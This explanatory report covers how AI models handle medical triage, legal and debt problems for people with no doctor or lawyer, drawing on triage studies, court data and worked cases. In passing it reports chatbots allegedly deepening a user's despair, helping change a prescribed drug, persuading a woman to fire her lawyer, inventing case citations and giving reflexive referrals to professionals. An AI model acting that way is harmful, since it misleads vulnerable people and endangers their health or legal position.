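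A California bill, AB 1988, would require chatbots to pause a conversation after two credible crisis expressions within 72 hours and refer the user to the 988 crisis line, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026) reports that the bill had reached the state Senate by May 2026. A pause could interrupt a chatbot that is deepening someone's despair, as the Raine family alleges one did to Adam. But in the exchange above, it could have cut the person off just as they admitted that what they would use was in the next room.

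## Responding to medical problems when no doctor is within reach

People in a medical emergency often don't know they are in one. If a patient with a numb leg asks "What is this?", an assistant can seldom answer from a few sentences of description. It can help more by working out how soon someone has to examine the leg and where the patient can afford to go.

### The order of a reply

The assistant should first rule out an emergency by asking the few questions whose answers would change where the person goes. The numb leg needs an examination today in any case, but to find out whether it needs one immediately, the assistant should ask three more questions: whether the patient has trouble passing urine, whether the skin between their legs is numb, and whether the leg is weak, cold or pale. A yes to any of them could mean a blocked artery or pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine,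 and either can do permanent damage within hours.

Models tend to skip asking about urgency when a message sounds harmless. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) gave three models four cases that opened with vague messages such as "leg sore maybe pulled it". In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question. With a short instruction to ask about urgency first, none of the 12 replies did. But even then, only one of the three models began by asking a vomiting patient, who had diabetes and had skipped insulin, about long-term illness or medication. With four cases and one run of each, the test can't show how common the problem is, but it suggests that a system prompt can more easily make a model ask questions before giving advice than make it ask the right ones.

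The assistant should then convey how urgent the problem is by naming a place and a time, such as "Go to the emergency department now" or "See a doctor by tomorrow evening." "Seek care if you're concerned" leaves the decision to someone who asked because they couldn't make it. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how chatbots judge urgency, criticises long replies that mix self-care, emergency warnings and questions. A frightened reader can take any of the three as the main advice.

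Then the assistant can say what is safe to do in the meantime and correct a risky plan, such as sleeping off chest pain. It should not help the user start, stop or change the dose of a prescribed drug, which ChatGPT allegedly helped the woman with epilepsy do.

The fourth step is to name the cheapest care that can provide the examination or test the problem needs. A pharmacist, for example, can look at a rash but can't scan a vein. Finally, the assistant should say what would change its advice. A checklist in *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, includes setting limits on any self-care the model suggests, for example by telling the patient to watch for 24 hours and get medical help if vomiting starts. Someone who pays for every visit also needs to know which signs mean they can stay at home.

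### What the ChatGPT Health test found

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing how well it judged urgency. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Nature Medicine* in February, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

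They wrote 30 scenarios and made two versions of each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added test and examination results. For each of these 60 cases, they varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient mentioned a barrier to care, and whether the patient repeated someone else's false reassurance or false alarm. That made 16 conditions per case and 960 replies. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had already used clinical guidelines to decide which levels were correct for each case, and in half of the cases only one was.

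| Correct advice | Replies | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | 65% | – |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 1% | 6% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 22% | 1% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | – | 52% |

The 52% in the last row, which made headlines as the share of emergencies that ChatGPT Health under-triaged, comes from two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people who lack insulin. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In some of them, ChatGPT Health mentioned a sign of failing breathing but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It missed no emergencies in a separate set of 128 replies about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and torn aortas. In the file published with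 *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, one of the journal's reviewers concluded that the model seemed to handle emergencies better than the paper had first suggested.

What other people had told the patient could also sway ChatGPT Health. In cases where doctors would accept either of two levels, a remark such as "my friend said it's nothing serious" raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, which the abstract describes as most of them, and nearly all the changed advice was still clinically acceptable. The effect still matters for people without a doctor, because a friend's opinion may be the only other one they have.

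The study also counted how often ChatGPT Health showed its banner for the 988 crisis line. In one scenario, a 27-year-old had thought about a particular method of suicide. The banner appeared in all 16 replies when the message described only symptoms, and in none when it also included normal blood test results. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the banner appeared more reliably when the danger was lower, and Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that it failed to appear when users described specific plans.

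The counts in Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplementary tables support a weaker conclusion. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 replies to people who had identified a method (17%) and in 25 of 128 replies to people who hadn't (20%). Two of the seven scenarios produced 39 of the 41 banners, so the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. The more serious finding is that 183 of the 224 replies had no banner, and that blood tests with no bearing on suicide risk could stop it from appearing.

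### How much survives the re-examination

OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The study's prompt did resemble an exam, with instructions to answer with one letter, use only the information in the message and not ask questions.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much this mattered in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the 60 basic cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied the wording of the question and the form of the answer. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the four emergency cases behind the 52% figure.

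| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, argued that models do better when patients write naturally. The researchers withdrew that claim after the fuller experiment didn't support it. In free text, the models typically told the patient to be seen today and to go to the emergency department if some further sign appeared. Two of the six models then sorted each answer into one of the four levels, and they counted this advice as "within 24–48 hours". So the same kind of advice could pass or fail depending on how it was recorded. The models may also have given different advice in different formats,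 and the experiment can't separate the two effects. It also didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, which wasn't available where the researchers work.

Given this evidence, 52% is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. The asthma result holds up better. When the case included no measurements, the six models sent the patient straight to the emergency department in at most a third of replies, whatever the format. However, the physician who checked the answers did not agree that the emergency department was the only right place for that patient, so part of this apparent failure is a disagreement between doctors.

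The most important result for people without a doctor got less attention. In free text, the six models chose an acceptable level in 85% of cases with test results and 73% of cases with symptoms alone. A user who can't get an appointment will usually have only symptoms to report.

Free-text answers carry another risk for patients who can't reach a doctor. About 60% of the free-text answers depended on something the patient still had to check, such as a glucose reading. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reasonably point out that triage works this way in conversation. But someone without insurance may not own a glucose meter, and a person who reads "urgent care, or the emergency department if it gets worse" may choose whichever costs less. The assistant should therefore ask whether the patient can do the check, and give a firm instruction if they can't.

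Newer models still make these mistakes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that GPT-5.5 did best of three models on patients' questions about breathing problems, but that all three rated some acute cases as less urgent than they were. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) simulates whole conversations, and the four best models judged urgency acceptably in 76% to 88% of them.

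### What happens when real people ask

All of these tests used written cases, in which a clinician has already decided which facts matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues left that decision to ordinary people. They asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, name the likely conditions and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine.

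Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, compared with fewer than 44.2% for people using them, who did about as well as the control group.

In the transcripts, models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 69% of conversations, so about 26 of the 60 lost percentage points were due to the model not having the right facts or misreading them. The other 34 or so were lost when the model mentioned the right condition but the person left it out of their answer. Models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only a third of these were correct, so users had to pick the right one from a mostly wrong list. In one pair of conversations, two people described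 symptoms of the same kind of brain bleed in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and far stronger models have since replaced the three it tested. But better medical knowledge wouldn't fix the main problem, because the models already had the knowledge to answer correctly. The participants also weren't ill, and someone in pain may describe their symptoms more or less carefully than a volunteer. Kenny Lin, a family physician, concludes in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* that chatbots have to get much better at asking about things patients don't know are relevant.

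A larger, newer trial supports this. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to describe their own symptoms to one of five versions of an AI agent. One version let the user lead, as most chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user and were about 28% more accurate on average. Fixed questions from a medical textbook worked about as well as questions the model chose, so a developer could start with a standard list.

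In a blinded comparison, physicians also rated the agent's lists of possible diagnoses as more accurate than lists other clinicians made from the same transcripts, though those clinicians couldn't ask their own questions. The trial didn't measure whether the agent sent people to the right place in time. The researchers could check accuracy only for the 9% of participants who reported a clinician's diagnosis, which leaves out anyone who never reached a clinician.

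Little is known about what people do after such conversations. In a Saudi survey, *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 22.3% of participants said they had postponed a medical visit because AI had reassured them, and 25.3% said they had sought care because AI recommended it. These figures don't show whether those decisions were right.

### When the user can't pay or can't travel

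Some patients in the ChatGPT Health test mentioned poor insurance, lack of transport or trouble getting off work. These barriers had no significant effect on how urgently ChatGPT Health told patients to seek care. Among urgent and emergency cases with one correct answer, it under-triaged 14.3% of patients who mentioned a barrier and 17.0% of those who didn't. The sample was too small to show whether barriers matter, because the result is compatible with anything from a seven-eighths cut in the odds of under-triage to a near doubling.

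A barrier such as lack of insurance shouldn't change how urgent the problem is, but it should change the route to care. The study scored only urgency, so even a firm finding of no effect wouldn't show that these patients get the advice they need. None of the research described here measures whether a model names a clinic the user can afford when they say "I have no insurance." A company could test this cheaply by adding one sentence about money or transport to existing cases and checking both the urgency and the route to care in each reply.

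Models may not adapt well by default. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) put mental health cases to 41 models and found that 95% of replies to patients and caregivers recommended a professional, compared with 66% when the same question appeared to come from a clinician. That advice is often right, but it is reflexive when the person has just explained that they can't see a professional.

Chatbots may also favour care that costs money. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues randomly offered patients at a large Chinese hospital a chatbot before their appointments, across more than 10,000 visits. The chatbot attached warnings to most mentions of medication but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Patients who were offered it were 4.6 percentage points less likely to get a prescription and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, although only 17% of them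 used it.

Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to developers' fear of liability, since a company risks more by recommending a drug than a scan. The pattern could also reflect sound medicine, because doctors overprescribe antibiotics, one of the drugs the chatbot warned about most. Total spending didn't change, and these patients all had a doctor who could overrule the chatbot. For someone who has no doctor and pays the full cost of their care, advice to get a scan is useful only if the assistant also explains what the result would help decide, whether a cheaper test could come first, and where to ask for the price.

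An uninsured patient may be able to afford only one visit, and an assistant can help them make the most of it. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Barr, 2026) reports a trial in which 802 US adults used Google's AI to prepare for appointments. An agent that gathered the patient's history, ranked their questions by importance and wrote a summary helped more than a plain chatbot built on the same model. The trial did not observe the appointments themselves.

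### A worked case: a sore calf and no insurance

A 31-year-old woman in the United States writes, "Calf's been sore since Saturday, think I pulled it. No insurance so please don't just say see a doctor. Can I massage it and go to work?" A sore calf is usually a strain, but a blood clot in a deep vein can feel the same, and part of the clot can break off and travel to the lungs.

The assistant replies, "I'd hold off on massaging it for now. It may well be a pulled muscle, but I want to rule out a clot first. Are you short of breath, or have you had any chest pain, fainting or coughing up blood?" If she had any of these symptoms, she would need an ambulance, but she says no. The assistant asks whether the sore calf is more swollen than the other, and she says it is, a bit. It then asks whether she has recently had a long journey, an operation or an injury, and whether she takes the pill or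 other hormones. She spent eleven hours on a bus on Friday and takes a contraceptive pill containing oestrogen.

The assistant can now tell her how urgent this is: "You need someone to check this for a clot today." The physicians in the ChatGPT Health test accepted either the emergency department or a doctor within 24 to 48 hours for a swollen calf after a long journey. Hua and colleagues expected a same-day check in a very similar case. A check today is a sensible middle option, and it leaves her a few hours to find somewhere cheaper than a hospital.

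Until then she should not massage the leg, work a shift on her feet, or take aspirin as a home treatment for a clot. She can ask the clinician whether to stay on the pill.

She needs a place that can examine her leg and arrange an ultrasound scan. If the clinician thinks a clot is unlikely, a blood test may be enough to rule it out. The assistant suggests that she first call a federally funded community health center, which bases its fees on income, and ask, "Can you check me for a leg clot today, and get me a scan today if I need one?" If the center can't, she should ask an urgent care clinic the same question before paying for a visit, because she may have to pay again elsewhere if the clinic can't help.

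If nobody has agreed to see her by two o'clock, she should go to a hospital emergency department. US law requires nearly all emergency departments to examine anyone who comes in and to stabilise anyone who has an emergency, whether or not they can pay.

She writes, "I can't do an ER bill." The assistant shouldn't then decide that the clot can wait until Monday. It tells her that the hospital can still bill her, but that nonprofit hospitals must have a written financial assistance policy. It suggests that she ask for the application form before she leaves, and offers to help her fill it in. She may be more willing to go if she has some idea of how to deal with the bill.

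The assistant then gives her a summary to read out: "My left calf has been painful and swollen since Saturday, after eleven hours on a bus. I take the combined pill. I haven't had an injury, and I have no chest pain or breathlessness. I haven't checked whether clots run in my family." The last sentence is there so the clinician knows that nobody has asked about her family history yet.

Finally, the assistant tells her what would change the plan. If she has chest pain or breathlessness, or faints, she should call 911 at once. If the clinic finds no clot, she can go back to treating her leg for a strain. Had she answered the assistant's three questions differently, describing a sudden pull during a run and no swelling, long journey or hormones, it could have suggested resting the leg for a day or two and getting help if it swelled, instead of a visit today.

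### Cures, diagnoses and false hope

Some people turn to an assistant after doctors have failed to diagnose them, and sometimes it helps. Bean and colleagues cite a 2023 report about a boy with chronic pain who had seen 17 doctors. His mother entered the notes from his MRI scan into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a condition in which tissue holds the spinal cord in place and stretches it. A neurosurgeon then confirmed the diagnosis.

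Nobody knows how many families got a plausible but wrong suggestion, because newspapers rarely cover these cases. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) collects some anecdotes of harm. In one, ChatGPT falsely reassured an elderly man having a transient ischaemic attack (a brief loss of blood flow to the brain that often precedes a stroke), which delayed his care.

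The boy's mother had an idea that a specialist could check against an existing scan. An assistant can aim for the same with other undiagnosed patients by putting their symptoms and past results in date order, suggesting two or three possibilities that nobody seems to have ruled out, and saying which test or specialist could settle each one. It should also say that most such suggestions are wrong, so that the patient doesn't spend their savings on the first one.

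A dying patient may tell an assistant, "They say there's nothing left. You've read every paper. Find me the one thing that works." The assistant should ask what the doctors said, because "nothing left" might mean that no treatment can cure the disease, that the hospital has no suitable trial, or that the insurer refused to pay. If no cure exists, the assistant could say, "I don't know of anything that cures this, and I don't want to give you a list that suggests I do. I can help you find out whether a trial would take you, and what could make the coming weeks better."

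An AI that suggests a clinical trial or palliative care, which treats symptoms and distress, has to be honest about both. Early trials mainly test whether a drug is safe and at what dose, and few participants are cured. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register, also lists some studies that charge patients to take part, and a listing doesn't mean that the government has approved the treatment. Palliative care can do more than patients expect. In a 2010 trial by Jennifer Temel and colleagues, 151 people with advanced lung cancer had standard care, either alone or with early palliative care. Those who had palliative care had a better quality of life and lived a median of 11.6 months, compared with 8.9 months for the others. Later trials have confirmed the benefit to quality of life more consistently than the longer survival.

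People who have run out of options are also the most likely to buy unproven treatments. The danger is greatest when such a treatment replaces one that works. Skyler Johnson and colleagues reported in 2018 that people with curable cancers who chose alternative medicine alone were two and a half times as likely to die during the study as similar patients who had standard treatment. Patients chose their own treatment, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

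If the dying patient asks about a clinic abroad that offers stem cell infusions, the assistant can say that it knows of no good evidence for the treatment. Flatly calling it a scam may end the conversation without changing his mind. The assistant can also give him questions to send to the clinic: how many people with his disease it has treated, what happened to all of them, where it published the results, and what he would pay if he became too ill to finish. The assistant should point out warning signs, such as the same treatment offered for many unrelated diseases, testimonials instead of data, or a demand for full payment in advance. If he decides to try a herbal remedy at home, the assistant can urge him to keep taking his pain medicine and to ask a pharmacist whether the two are safe together.

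## Responding to legal and money problems without a lawyer or adviser

Advice to consult a lawyer is often little use to a tenant facing eviction who can't afford one. US courts must provide a lawyer for a criminal defendant who can't afford one, but there is no such constitutional right in eviction, debt and most other civil cases. The Legal Services Corporation, the largest funder of free civil legal help in the United States, reported in *More than Half of Americans Mistakenly Think They Have a Right to an Attorney* that 56% of people wrongly expected a free lawyer in civil cases. An assistant should therefore tell the tenant early that the judge probably won't appoint one.

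### Who gets a lawyer

*The Justice Gap* (2022), LSC's latest survey of unmet legal need, covered about 5,000 adults. It found that low-income Americans got too little legal help, or none, for 92% of their civil legal problems. Among those who hadn't sought help with at least one problem, 46% gave cost as a reason.

About half of the people who do ask for free legal help get any. Of the 3.7 million who approach legal aid offices in a year, the Legal Services Corporation (LSC) expects the offices to help 1.1 million fully and 800,000 partly, and to turn away 1.8 million, The Indiana Citizen reports. Only 29% of those helped, or about one applicant in seven, get a lawyer for the whole case, according to LSC. LSC published these figures in a request for more money, so it has a reason to stress the shortage, but even if the number turned away were half as large, 900,000 people a year would get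 no help.

The income limits are also low. In 2026, a single person qualifies with an income of up to $19,950 and a family of four with up to $41,250, according to LSC. *How the Struggle to Afford Lawyers Affects Middle-Income Americans* (The Pew Charitable Trusts, 2026) reports that middle-income people almost never get a free lawyer.

State courts receive about 20 million civil cases a year, and in roughly three-quarters of them one or both sides have no lawyer, according to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026). In Los Angeles eviction cases in 2023, nearly 92% of landlords had lawyers, compared with about 14% of tenants. More than half of the tenants never filed an answer, the defendant's written response to the claim. About a third of cases ended in a default judgment, which a landlord can win without a trial when the tenant doesn't respond.

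In some places, though, a referral to a lawyer is the best thing an assistant can offer. Five states, 20 cities and two counties now guarantee lawyers to eligible tenants, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Tenant Right to Counsel* (2026). In Detroit, 95% of eligible tenants who look for a lawyer get one, while in places without a guarantee only 4% of tenants have one. The assistant therefore has to ask where the tenant lives to judge whether a referral is likely to help.

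### The order of work

The assistant should first get the deadline from the papers, because frightened people may misremember dates. It should then find out which court or creditor sent them, and where. *When courts meet GenAI* (Butler, 2026) names jurisdiction, timing and procedure as the factors that make generic AI tools unreliable. The assistant should look up the rule on the court's own website and show the user the page, since the deadline may have changed after the model was trained.

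Before it explains any options, the assistant should check that the user isn't about to do something they can't take back.

| Step | Why it is hard to undo | What to do for now |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a court summons | The other side can win by default | File an answer by the deadline, even a short one |
| Signing an agreement to pay or move out | One late payment may let the landlord evict without a trial | Ask for a copy and have someone else read it |
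| Paying a little towards a very old debt | In many US states this restarts the time limit for suing | Ask the collector in writing to prove the debt |
| Borrowing against a home to clear card debts | Missed payments can then cost the user the home | Talk to a free debt adviser first |

The assistant can set out two or three options, and the likely cost of each, in plain words. One person who had gone to court without a lawyer told IAALS, a legal research institute in Denver, that understanding the system was "like speaking another language".

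When the assistant then drafts a document, it should use only facts the user has given it and leave a visible gap for anything missing. If it fills a gap with an invented claim such as "I have always paid on time", the user may swear to something false. It should also warn users against typing admissions they wouldn't want the other side to read, because chats with an AI generally lack the legal protection of a conversation with a lawyer.

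Last, the AI should name free services that take the user's kind of case, such as a court self-help centre, a tenants' union or a law school clinic.

### Whether AI helps people in court

Most of the encouraging evidence comes from professionals using AI. In *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2025) surveyed 202 legal aid workers and gave 91 people paid AI tools for up to two months. Afterwards, 90% of the pilot participants said they were more productive. According to Law360's *Study Sees Promise For Gen AI Tools In Closing Justice Gap*, a randomly chosen subset also got office hours, examples from colleagues and other support, and 88% of them reported positive effects, compared with 62% of the rest.

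These are workers' own impressions and don't show whether clients did any better. Participants also managed the risk by sticking to safer tasks, such as summarising documents, writing first drafts and turning legal language into plain English. A public assistant can do the same tasks, but most tenants can't spot a bad draft the way a legal aid lawyer can. Stanford Law School (2026) had student teams build AI tools with legal aid groups in the first half of 2026, and by the summer none was ready for the public.

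Some people have succeeded without a lawyer. A fellowship essay by Pathak (2026) describes Lynn White, a tenant in a California trailer park who had lost a jury trial over an eviction notice and could not continue with her lawyer. She owed more than $55,000 in back rent and penalties, and turned to ChatGPT as the only resource she had left. NBC News reported in 2025 that she got the eviction overturned.

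Court records suggest that her success is unusual. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million federal civil cases and found that the share brought by people without lawyers rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% after it. Cohen-Sasson also checked a smaller set of complaints for signs of AI drafting. Complaints with strong signs cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others, and the people who filed them were no more likely to win.

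This doesn't prove that AI weakens a case. If a chatbot helps people file hopeless claims they would otherwise have dropped, the dismissal rate goes up, even if every document is better than they could have written alone. Even so, before an assistant drafts a claim, it should say whether the claim looks likely to fail and what losing could cost.

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found almost the same rise in self-representation. In a sample of 1,600 complaints, the share containing AI-written text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Outcomes changed little, with dismissals rising from about 60% to 63% and settlements from 20% to 23%, while fewer than 1% of people without lawyers won, according to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*.

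Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT, and that growing household debt could explain it. That is a fair point, and Shah and Levy don't claim to have shown causation. The response also objects that nobody had tested the AI detector on legal writing, which is less convincing because Shah and Levy ran it on 800 complaints from before ChatGPT and it wrongly flagged only one.

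All these people were suing someone in federal court. The tenant is defending a case in state court, where filing an answer on time prevents the default judgment that decides so many evictions. AI could well be more useful there, since a plain, accurate answer takes less legal skill than a winning complaint, but the federal figures don't show whether it is. Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of the civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, filed this year in state court in two California counties, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*.

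### Invented citations

A language model can cite a court case that doesn't exist, with a plausible name, court and page number. In 2023 a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI, most of them about people without lawyers, according to a database kept by researcher Damien Charlotin. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* gave an earlier count of 712 decisions, about 90% of them from 2025.

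In Canada, self-represented people submitted the fictitious cases in 87 of 111 decisions that Law360 Canada examined. The true totals are higher because some fakes go undetected. None of these counts gives the share of AI-assisted filings that contain a fake, so they can't show whether newer models invent fewer cases.

Courts have punished both lawyers and people without lawyers for false citations. In October 2026 a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. US courts had fined at least 24 people without lawyers by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. Canadian courts have thrown out some people's claims, according to National Magazine's *The missing defendant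 in Canada’s fictitious case law crisis*.

Filing too many documents can also get a case dismissed. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare for US federal courts* describes a man living in his car who used ChatGPT and Claude to file a complaint with 50 additional documents. The judge dismissed it and said the court would shred anything else he sent. An assistant lets such a user down by drafting even more documents, and it should suggest one short filing instead.

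The simplest way to avoid bad citations is to leave them out. A tenant's answer to a lawsuit usually needs facts and a choice of defences, and many courts provide a form for it. If a document does need a case, the user should open it in a free database such as CourtListener and check that it exists, that it supports the point and that it comes from a court whose decisions count in the user's court. These steps won't catch every problem. Hicks warns that AI also produces arguments that hurt the person making them in ways that are easy to miss, such as an admission that the tenant owes rent they have already paid.

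### Who may give legal advice

US states allow only licensed people to practise law, though they define legal practice differently. They commonly distinguish legal information from advice about one person's situation. O'Neal explains in *Pro Se Filings On the Rise with AI, LLM Support* that companies have sold blank legal forms for decades without being able to offer customers legal advice. A chatbot, however, can write a document based on the customer's own story.

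Pathak argues that AI can stay within the rules if it explains the law without applying it to anyone's facts, and transcribes documents that people have already chosen to file. This would be easy to enforce, but it leaves out what the tenant needs most, which is help working out which of ten possible defences fits, even after each has been clearly explained.

By March 2026, New York legislators were considering a bill that would ban AI tools from giving legal advice and let people sue chatbot owners who broke the ban. An insurer had also sued OpenAI for practising law without a licence, alleging that ChatGPT persuaded a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had settled. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence.

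AI companies' written policies are stricter than their practice. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal advice, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. OpenAI's Karan Singhal said at the time that ChatGPT's behaviour hadn't changed and that it would keep helping people understand legal information.

Rules cover money advice less consistently than legal advice. US investment advisers generally have to register with a regulator, but that requirement doesn't cover advice on which credit card bill to pay first. In the UK, a firm needs authorisation to advise someone on how to deal with a particular debt, but not to publish general information.

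Supporters of a ban can point out that a lawyer who gives bad advice may lose their licence or have to compensate the client, while a chatbot user may have no remedy. They can add that the woman in the insurer's lawsuit had a lawyer before she took the chatbot's alleged advice. But under a ban, most tenants would lose the only advice they can get, while their landlords kept their lawyers. The licensing rules also restrict human helpers. In 2025 a federal appeals court lifted an order protecting Upsolve, a nonprofit that wanted to train volunteers to help New Yorkers answer debt lawsuits.

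The case against a complete ban is stronger than the case for one, at least for people who have no lawyer. Chien and Kim suggest letting legal aid groups test AI tools under supervision and certifying the ones that work, which would give users some protection without turning them away. Until legislators settle the question, an assistant can say that it isn't a lawyer, show the user the relevant rule, and ask which facts of their situation match it. It should never advise a user to fire their lawyer based on a chat, but it can help them write down their complaint and look for a second opinion.

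### Debt, and paying to get out of it

A man with four credit cards asks which one to stop paying. The assistant should first make sure that he is covering rent, power, food, tax and any child support, because missing those payments can lead to losing his home or going to court sooner than missing a card payment would. Then it should ask whether any card company has sued him. According to Georgetown Law, a handful of companies bring most of the predatory debt lawsuits and count on winning by default, so if he has received a summons, he has to respond to it before dealing with anything else.

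Free debt advisers go through a person's whole budget and all the options, including bankruptcy. In the US, nonprofit credit counsellors can also arrange a debt management plan, in which the card companies cut their interest rates and the person repays the full balance, usually for a small monthly fee. A debt settlement company, by contrast, typically tells customers to stop paying their cards and save up, then offers the lenders a lump sum smaller than the debt and takes a share.

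For the figures below, suppose the man's cards charge 24% interest and he can pay 500 a month towards the 19,000 he owes. Suppose also that either a counsellor gets the rate down to 8%, or a settlement company gets every lender to accept half of what he owes and charges him 20% of the original debt.

| Route | Total paid | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep paying at 24% | About 36,000 | 6 years |
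| Debt management plan at 8% | About 22,000, plus the monthly fee | 3 years 8 months |
| Debt settlement | 13,300, if every lender agrees | 2 years 3 months |

Settlement is risky, although it looks cheapest and a salesperson will say it is. The lenders don't have to agree, and during those 27 months they can add interest and late fees or sue him. He may also owe tax on the part they write off. FTC rules forbid companies that sell debt relief by phone from charging before they have settled a debt, so he has good reason to hang up if one asks for money upfront. Credit counsellors are also biased, because card companies provide some of their funding, so he should ask the counsellor directly whether bankruptcy would suit him better.

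The closest evidence on AI and financial hardship comes from people who help others claim benefits. Nava built a chatbot that draws on vetted sources and tested it in a randomised trial with 125 caseworkers, who answered hypothetical client questions. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that seeing the chatbot's answers improved the caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average, with the largest gains on the hardest questions. Use of the tool tended to decline during a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles.

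A trained caseworker looking up benefit rules is in a very different situation from a frightened man choosing between a payment plan and bankruptcy. To find out whether an assistant helps someone like him, researchers would have to follow people in debt for a year or more and record what they paid in fees, whether lenders won judgments against them and whether they kept their homes. Neither the caseworker trial nor the court studies did this, so a developer shouldn't use them to promise that an assistant will leave people better off.

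### Gambling losses and scams

A gambler who has lost 4,000 may ask an AI for a way to win it back with their last 1,000. The AI has good reason to decline, because even in a fair game, someone who plays until they either recover the 4,000 or lose the 1,000 will lose it four times out of five. Casinos and bookmakers offer worse odds than a fair game.

When someone's debt comes from gambling, the assistant can help them block themselves from betting sites, switch on their bank's gambling block and ask someone they trust to look after their savings for a while. These steps should come before any new loan to pay off the debt, since the person could bet with the borrowed money. The assistant should also give them a gambling helpline and ask about suicidal thoughts, because financial ruin raises the risk of suicide.

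Scammers look for people who have run out of options. Some offer a guaranteed loan for a fee, or promise to save a home if the owner signs it over. Others contact people who have already lost money to fraud and offer to recover it. Suppose a woman writes, "The bank won't help, but this agent can get my 6,000 back. He just needs 900 first." The assistant should tell her plainly that this is almost certainly a second scam and that she shouldn't send the 900. A softer reply, such as "It may be worth checking his credentials," could leave her to lose that money too.

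If she has already paid, she should ring her bank straight away, using the number on her card, and ask it to stop or reverse the payment. The assistant can help her write down what happened while she waits on hold. It may also need to reassure her that she can tell the bank everything, because fraudsters often coach victims to lie about what a payment is for.

### A worked case: five days left to answer

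A tenant in Los Angeles writes, "I got an eviction notice. I had ten days to answer and I've used five. Legal aid doesn't pick up the phone and I can't afford a lawyer. Tell me what to write."

The assistant replies, "You still seem to have time, so let's check the date. Does the first page say 'Summons', with the name of a court and a case number?" A landlord's own notice would need a different response, because there would be no court case to answer yet. Her page does say "Summons", so the assistant asks when and how she got it. She says a man handed it to her last Tuesday.

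Until the end of 2024, California gave tenants five court days to answer. A model relying on the old rule would tell her that her answer is due tonight. The limit is now ten court days, which exclude weekends and court holidays. The assistant confirms this on the court's website and counts from last Wednesday. With no holidays in between, her answer is due next Tuesday. The assistant suggests filing by Friday, so that she has two court days left if the clerk rejects the form.

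A tenant writes that her landlord's lawyer called and offered to drop the case if she signs an agreement to move out by the end of the month. The assistant tells her not to sign anything tonight, and that talking to the lawyer doesn't extend her court deadline. Then it asks what the landlord says she owes.

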